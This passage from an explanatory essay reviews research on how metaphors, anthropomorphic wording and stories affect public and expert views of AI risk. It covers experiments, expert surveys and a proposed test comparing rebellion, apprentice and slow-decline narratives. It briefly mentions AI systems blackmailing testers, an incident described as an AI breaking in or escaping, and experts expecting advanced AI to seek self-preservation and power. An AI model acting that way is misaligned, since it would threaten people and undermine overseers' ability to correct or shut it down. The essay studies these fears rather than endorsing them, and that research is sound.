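| Language models, anthropomorphic | 175 | −0.29 | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| Language models, plain | 162 | −0.41 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Recommendation systems, anthropomorphic | 191 | −0.75 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | −0.69 | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Dangers of AI | 97 | −0.14 | −0.40 | −0.32 |

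Hou and colleagues judged the results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by the probability under the other. They treated a factor above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong evidence, and between one-third and 3 as inconclusive.

The study measured 13 outcomes, including who should take responsibility when AI causes harm and whether AI will replace doctors. With the two subjects combined, the data for 12 outcomes favoured the hypothesis that anthropomorphic language has no effect, with Bayes factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. For loss of control, the data were about seven times as probable if the language had no effect as if it had one.

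A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one. Hou and colleagues treated half a point on a five-point scale as a small but meaningful effect, although that is about twice the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines. When they assumed effects half that size, the factor for loss of control among readers of the recommendation articles fell from 4.9 to 2.6, which is inconclusive. The evidence against large effects is therefore stronger than the evidence against small ones.

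Across both subjects, anthropomorphic language changed the raw average for views on loss of control by 0.03 points. The published p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.11 points either way, so an effect as large as the 0.25 points from Hoes and Gilardi's headlines is unlikely, though one of 0.1 is possible.

The subject of the articles mattered much more than the way they described it. Agreement that humans may lose control fell in every group, because the researchers used milder statements before the reading than after it. For example, one of the earlier statements was that humans may come to rely too heavily on AI, and one of the later ones was that they may become unable to turn it off. Everyone saw the same two sets of statements, so the groups can still be compared. Agreement fell by an average of 0.35 points among people who read about language models and by 0.72 among those who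 read about recommendation systems. The gap of 0.37 was about twelve times the difference made by anthropomorphic language. One of the articles on language models explained that nobody knows exactly how they work, and one of the later statements was that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands.

The articles on the dangers of AI included a paper on catastrophic risks, a news report about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail tests. After reading them, people had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor above 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37).

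On loss of control, the result for the group that read the warnings was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 0.68. But the test compared the group's answers before and after reading, and the statements were stronger the second time, so the result also reflects that change. The group's agreement fell less than any other group's, and much less than that of people who read about recommendation systems, so the warnings may have increased concern about losing control.

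Hou and colleagues also tested whether people pick up anthropomorphic language from what they read. Participants described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before reading and a different one afterwards, and an AI model counted the anthropomorphic phrases. People who had read about the dangers of AI used more of them the second time. The researchers call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, which is inconclusive by their own threshold of 3. The second picture may also have invited more such phrases. The combined data leaned towards no difference between the anthropomorphic and plain versions, but that Bayes factor, 2.89, was also just below the threshold.

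The experiment is a fair test of one reading session, which took an average of 38 minutes including the surveys. It can't show what years of such language might do. Most participants had probably already read many times that AI "thinks" or "learns", and a few pages of plain description may not undo that. Hou and colleagues also chose neutral articles that explained a technology. "Decides" in an explanation of how Netflix suggests films is much less dramatic than "rogue" or "escaped" in a report of a break-in. A separate experiment would be needed to test whether headlines about the Hugging Face incident made readers more afraid.

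### Echoes and amplifiers

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports experiments that tested metaphors for AI, but the metaphors were about bias. FrameWorks is a non-profit that advises campaigners on how to present social issues. Between July 2022 and March 2023, it ran three surveys of 7,867 American adults in total. Participants either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or went straight to the questions.

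One message said that AI results often "echo" the biases of the society that produces the data. Its readers scored 1.75% higher than people who had read nothing on a measure of belief that biased AI-generated text and images cause harm. A second message used the same metaphor but added that AI also echoes the interests of the powerful, and its readers scored 6.5% higher. FrameWorks recommends using the metaphor together with an explanation of social power. Both messages used the metaphor, so the explanation probably accounts for more of the effect than the metaphor does.

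Another message compared AI to an amplifier that makes existing bias louder. Its readers were about 4% less likely to see AI as unbiased and about 4% more likely to believe that biased AI causes harm. But the control group read nothing, so these effects could have come from the metaphor or just from being told that AI can be biased. A control message that made the same point without a metaphor, like "Crime is a problem" in the study by Steen and colleagues, would have helped distinguish the two.

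Chance may also explain some of the successes. FrameWorks Institute tested 32 messages, each with five sets of questions, which gives at least 160 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about eight would look significant even if every message had no effect. The published charts show only the results that support its recommendations, so it is hard to judge how many would hold up in a new sample.

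Two FrameWorks messages that used no metaphor explained that people choose the data, design the system, check the results and put them to use. People who read them were 4% and 6% less likely to agree that AI doesn't need humans. A story about machines rebelling against their makers is less plausible to someone who thinks the machines can't run without people. But the messages may not leave readers better informed, because by late 2026 AI agents could do far more without supervision than the systems FrameWorks described.

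### A direct test of the three stories

None of these experiments compared the rebellion, apprentice and slow-decline stories with one another. Hou and colleagues say that few controlled experiments measure how language affects people's views of AI. Young and Carpenter ran a survey experiment in 2018 on science fiction and "killer robots", but it concerned weapons that armies might choose to use, not AI that escapes human control.

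A direct test could use the invented case of the hospital's booking system. Four groups would read reports that have the same length and facts and differ only in interpretation. Every report would mention that the hospital had handed one task after another to the system over six years, so that the slow-decline version has facts to interpret.

| Report | How it presents the events | Likely target of blame | Likely choice of policy |
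|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | The system turned on the hospital | The machine and whoever built it | Switch it off and ban similar systems |
| Apprentice | The system obeyed a careless order too literally | The manager who gave the order | Clearer orders, trial runs and fewer permissions |
| Slow decline | The hospital had been giving up control for years | Everyone who went along, or nobody | Keep staff in practice and limit what the hospital hands over |
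| Plain | The events in order, with no interpretation | No prediction | No prediction |

The predictions in the table are guesses based on the plots. Before the main experiment, researchers could check them as Thibodeau and Boroditsky checked theirs, by asking a separate group how they would deal with a real rebel, an enchanted broom or a habit slowly getting out of hand. Researchers should also ask what each policy currently means to people, to avoid another dispute like the one over neighbourhood watch.

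After reading, participants would rate their worry about AI from 1 to 10 and divide 100 points of blame among the machine, its developer, the manager and the hospital. They would then choose one policy from the list. Researchers could also ask whether participants consider AI one of their two most important political issues. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether any difference had lasted.

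The experiment would need many participants, because the effects are likely to be small. Researchers usually want at least 80% power, where power is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. With 80% power and a 5% significance threshold, comparing two group averages requires about 15.7/*d*² people in each group. Here *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary.

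If one story raised worry by 0.2 standard deviations, about 390 people per group would be enough to detect the effect, or just under 1,600 in total. A difference of 0.1 would require about 1,570 per group, or almost 6,300 in total. A difference that small would move the average reader only from the 50th to the 54th percentile of the plain group's answers.

Past research suggests planning for the larger number. The average correlation in the later meta-analysis, 0.09, is equivalent to about 0.18 standard deviations. That figure compares a metaphor with plain language, and the difference between two metaphors could be smaller. For policy choices, researchers would need about 660 people per group to detect a difference of 7.6 percentage points, like the one in how often people chose patrols when crime was called a beast rather than a virus.

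Four groups also allow six comparisons between pairs. To test all six and correct for the extra chances of a false positive, the researchers would need about 2,420 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1. They could avoid most of the increase in sample size by naming one or two comparisons in advance, such as rebellion against apprentice on the choice of policy.

A single hospital story would not be enough, however many people read it, because one unusually vivid sentence could give the rebellion report a stronger effect. Researchers could also write versions about a bank, a power company and a school, and check whether the same interpretation had the same effect in each.

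The follow-up survey could also test Harari's claim that *The Terminator* makes people complacent. Before answering, half of each group would read that a year had passed without another incident. If Harari is right, this news should reassure people who read about a rebellion more than those who read about a slow decline.

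## How experts respond to wording and stories

The experiments on headlines and human-sounding language tested members of the public. AI researchers might be harder to influence, since they know the technology and many have heard the arguments before. One team tested this by randomly assigning thousands of researchers different versions of the same question.

### One catastrophe, three questions

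For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. The invitation offered $50 and did not mention risk. In October 2023, 15% of those contacted replied, a total of 2,778 people.

Nearly all of the experts estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause or time limit they were asked about varied.

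| Stated cause of extinction or disempowerment | Researchers | Median | Average | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The average in the second row is 3.2 percentage points higher than in the first. It should be no higher, because any catastrophe that comes from people losing control of advanced AI also comes from advances in AI. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. In a much smaller survey in 2022, the gap was 4.8 points.

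Naming a cause may make a catastrophe easier to picture, as a story does. Some researchers may also have answered a slightly different question, about what would happen *if* people could not control AI. The data fit either explanation.

The medians make the effect look larger than it is. Mentioning loss of control raised the share who answered 10% or more from 47% to 51%. Because hardly anyone chose a number between 5% and 10%, that small shift past half was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%.

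Nearly every participant also answered a fourth question. They assumed that machines would one day outperform people at every task, then divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The worst outcome, with extinction given as an example, received 9% on average. This was well below the 16.2% in the table's first row, although assuming such capable machines should, if anything, raise the estimate. It may have been lower because participants had to split the total among five outcomes.

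People who worry about AI may have been keener to reply. But in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace defends the survey's methods and reports that researchers who had given the subject little or very little thought had the same median, 5%. Grace also concedes that nobody knows how much of that 5% is extinction and how much is disempowerment. A researcher who expects humanity to lose its influence over a century, without anyone dying, could give the same answer as one who expects Skynet. Some participants mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their comments. The headlines of January 2024 left this out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how they announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

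In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare their results with a 2022 study of extinction alone. Its AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100, and its "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record, gave 0.38%. The two studies had different participants, so the wording may not explain the lower figures.

### Every task or every job

Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another 774 researchers answered a question about every *occupation*, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

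A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are 69 years apart. One possible reason is that the second group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. It may be easier to doubt that a machine could replace a surgeon than to doubt a general statement about tasks. Only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

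Even the form of the answer affected researchers' forecasts. Some gave the number of years until machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others gave the probability for fixed dates, and their answers put the 50% point at 34 years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review that still relies on the 2023 figures, cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect. But it describes the earlier date as a forecast for machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That is a much lower standard than doing every task, and it would make the gap far less puzzling.

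These forecasts are better evidence of what researchers believed than of what would happen. In little more than a year, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

### What researchers have answered since

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". Other surveys and interviews offer more recent data, though they used different questions.

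*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' participants said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two figures can't be used to measure a change in opinion, because the 2023 question was about optimism and didn't include stopping as an option. Opinion may well have shifted after the incidents of 2026, though.

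Researchers sound much less alarmed when asked what worries them most. In RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence. Malicious use ranked near the top with only 11%. This is compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe, because a researcher can take that chance seriously and still worry more about fraud this year. Similarly, many American voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their two most important issues.

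For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 prominent researchers at leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, which they could do without considering it their greatest worry. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI would improve itself explosively.

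### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

Stuart Russell gives an academic version of the apprentice story, warning that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In Grace and colleagues' survey, 54% of those asked called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Most did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

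Participants also judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Most (82%) thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait whose median rating fell below an even chance. Participants therefore found behaviour like the broom's more plausible than behaviour like Skynet's, but the first description is much milder and would fit an AI system that finds an unexpected way to win at chess.

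*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the reasons for such differences. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, about 10% of those invited, and found two clusters of beliefs.

In the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", people tended to agree that future AI will have no goals or drives of its own, that its users can always turn it off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", they expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People who saw AI as a tool also tended to want powerful AI sooner.

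The clusters are tendencies rather than separate camps. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. The apprentice's broom fits neither cluster because, like a tool, it has no drives of its own, but nobody in the workshop can turn it off.

Many participants didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Field found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew it only by name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) The term refers to the idea that systems with very different aims will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. The "AI alignment problem" was better known, but 33% had little or no familiarity with it.

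Most participants were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed with the idea it describes, that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Experts also had gaps in their knowledge of ordinary machine learning, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard statistical tool.

People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Only about 26 people were familiar with "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. About four of them (15%) agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

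Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The survey can't establish this, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read the literature than people who find the subject silly. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship in AI safety, where they would come across the terms and meet other people who were worried.

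Suppose a sample of 100 experts includes 10 safety researchers, all of whom know a term and are worried about AI risk. Of the other 90, 10 know the term, and half of those who know it and half of those who don't are worried. Then 15 of the 20 people who know the term are worried (75%), compared with 40 of the 80 who don't (50%). Learning the term changed nobody's mind in this example, but the difference could be mistaken for evidence that it causes concern.

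Experts can also know an argument and not accept it. Field cites LeCun as an expert who considers the risk effectively zero, and years earlier LeCun had publicly argued against the idea of machines with a survival instinct.

### Texts that experts like and texts that persuade

Field also ran a small randomised test of whether reading about the danger causes concern. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four texts:

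- An essay by Russell on why AI might pursue the wrong goals
- A warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general
- A vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- A *WIRED* article on AI misuse that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI, as a baseline

Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been chance, and Field found no reliable difference between the texts. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect, since only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text. Comparing the final answers of groups that size would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.84 standard deviations, or roughly one point on the five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines shifted the answers of members of the public by about a quarter of a point, which Field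 would probably have missed. The ten self-described experts at the Harvard book talk did not become more worried either, but so small a group adds little evidence.

Readers rated Russell's essay the most plausible and convincing of the four. One participant complained that the text they read offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to predictions that simply extended a line on a graph.

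This agrees with earlier work by Vael Gates, who interviewed about 100 AI experts in 2022. According to Field, Gates found that machine-learning researchers prefer material aimed at their own field, which tends to be written by machine-learning researchers and to be more technical and less philosophical. These features usually occur together, so it is hard to know which one readers were responding to. A philosophical essay by a respected engineer might do as well as a technical one. Field's readers also showed that liking a text is different from changing one's mind.

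Field also asked participants for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another named the belief that the danger comes from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". A third named the belief that people can turn off AIs that behave badly. The first two answers reject the rebellion story, while the third rejects the usual reassurance against it. Field suspects that experts dismiss the danger partly because of cartoonish versions of it, such as *The Terminator*, but did not test this.

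### What scholars believe the public believes

In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars who study AI and its future, from fields including computing, literature and social science, for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). All of them thought that popular stories about AI were unhelpfully polarised between positive ones, in which AI solves every problem or works like magic, and negative ones, in which it takes over the world or takes the listener's job.

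Participants mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other film, followed by *2001: A Space Odyssey*. One scientist read *2001* much as Soares reads the broom, as a software error in which HAL's designers had put the mission above the lives of the crew. Participants complained that such films usually don't show the designers and operators, which makes the conflict look like one between humans and machines. Another participant expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator".

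Many experts disliked the storytellers as much as the stories. They blamed film-makers, the media and technology companies for exaggerating to attract attention or sell products, and pointed out that a narrow group of mostly white men had written much of the science fiction.

They wanted more stories about ordinary life and what people want from AI. Their examples included gardening, care for the elderly, climate models and discrimination. One participant with very poor eyesight longed for a self-driving car, while their partner distrusted the idea. Another wondered how people would feel about AI if their first story about it had been *WALL-E*, in which a robot cleans up humanity's mess. One of the people Anthis and colleagues interviewed, however, named the same film as the future they feared.

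Chubb and colleagues note that they studied what scholars believe about AI stories, not the stories in circulation or their effects. The interviewers also asked which stories were missing, so it is unsurprising that everyone could think of some. Later research casts doubt on two of the scholars' beliefs about the public. Several thought that "artificial intelligence" makes people think of killer robots, but when Americans chose their own metaphors in 2023 and 2024, tools, brains and search engines were more common than robots of any kind. The scholars also thought that stories about superintelligence distract people from present harms, but Hoes and Gilardi found no good evidence of this among newspaper readers. Neither result proves the scholars wrong about 2020, before ChatGPT gave most people their own experience of AI to draw on.

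Some of the scholars' objections are less convincing now than when they were made. One scientist called the idea that AI could substitute for humans "absolute nonsense", which is harder to defend now that AI agents have written software and proved theorems. The scholars also wanted stories about everyday life, and the case for those doesn't depend on AI's abilities remaining limited.

In Grace and colleagues' survey, 55% of AI researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. The survey did not test what the public understands, and the median participant put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or more.

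### From an analogy to a rule

An analogy could matter more in a court or a ministry than in a newspaper, because legal rules depend on how things are classified. Suppose a patient sues because the hospital's booking system deleted an appointment. If the system is like a defective product, the manufacturer may have to pay. If it is like an employee, the hospital is responsible for what it does at work. If it is like a tiger, many legal systems would hold the keeper responsible, even if the keeper had been careful. Comparisons can also suggest who should oversee AI. A health regulator might inspect a system that resembles a medical device, while a government that thinks of AI as a weapon might put its defence ministry in charge.

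*Olmstead v. United States* (1928) shows how this can work. The US Supreme Court had to decide whether federal agents had carried out a search when they tapped a bootlegger's telephone lines without entering his house. Chief Justice William Howard Taft compared the wires to the highways beside them, which are not part of anyone's home, and the majority ruled there had been no search. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, endorsing a comparison with a sealed letter, which officials could not open without a warrant. The Court did not extend that protection to telephone calls until 1967.

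Even in this case, the analogy may not have decided the result. The majority also relied on the fact that the agents had never entered the house, and judges may pick a comparison to explain a conclusion they have already reached.

The evidence about AI policy is weaker. Chubb and colleagues write that fictional stories influence current decisions, but their interviews with scholars can't establish that. Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face break-in when they introduced their AI Kill Switch Act, and the bill's name suggests a machine that somebody may have to kill. This shows that the incident and the image entered the debate. To show that they changed its outcome, a historian would need evidence such as an earlier draft without the switch or a legislator who changed sides because of the incident or the image.

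The closest thing to such evidence is Paul's account, in the interviews by Anthis and colleagues, of an ethics committee that broke up over whether to treat AI as a moral agent. Field found much the same disagreement among experts, and here it seems to have done practical harm. But this is one member's recollection, and the committee may have failed for reasons unrelated to metaphors.
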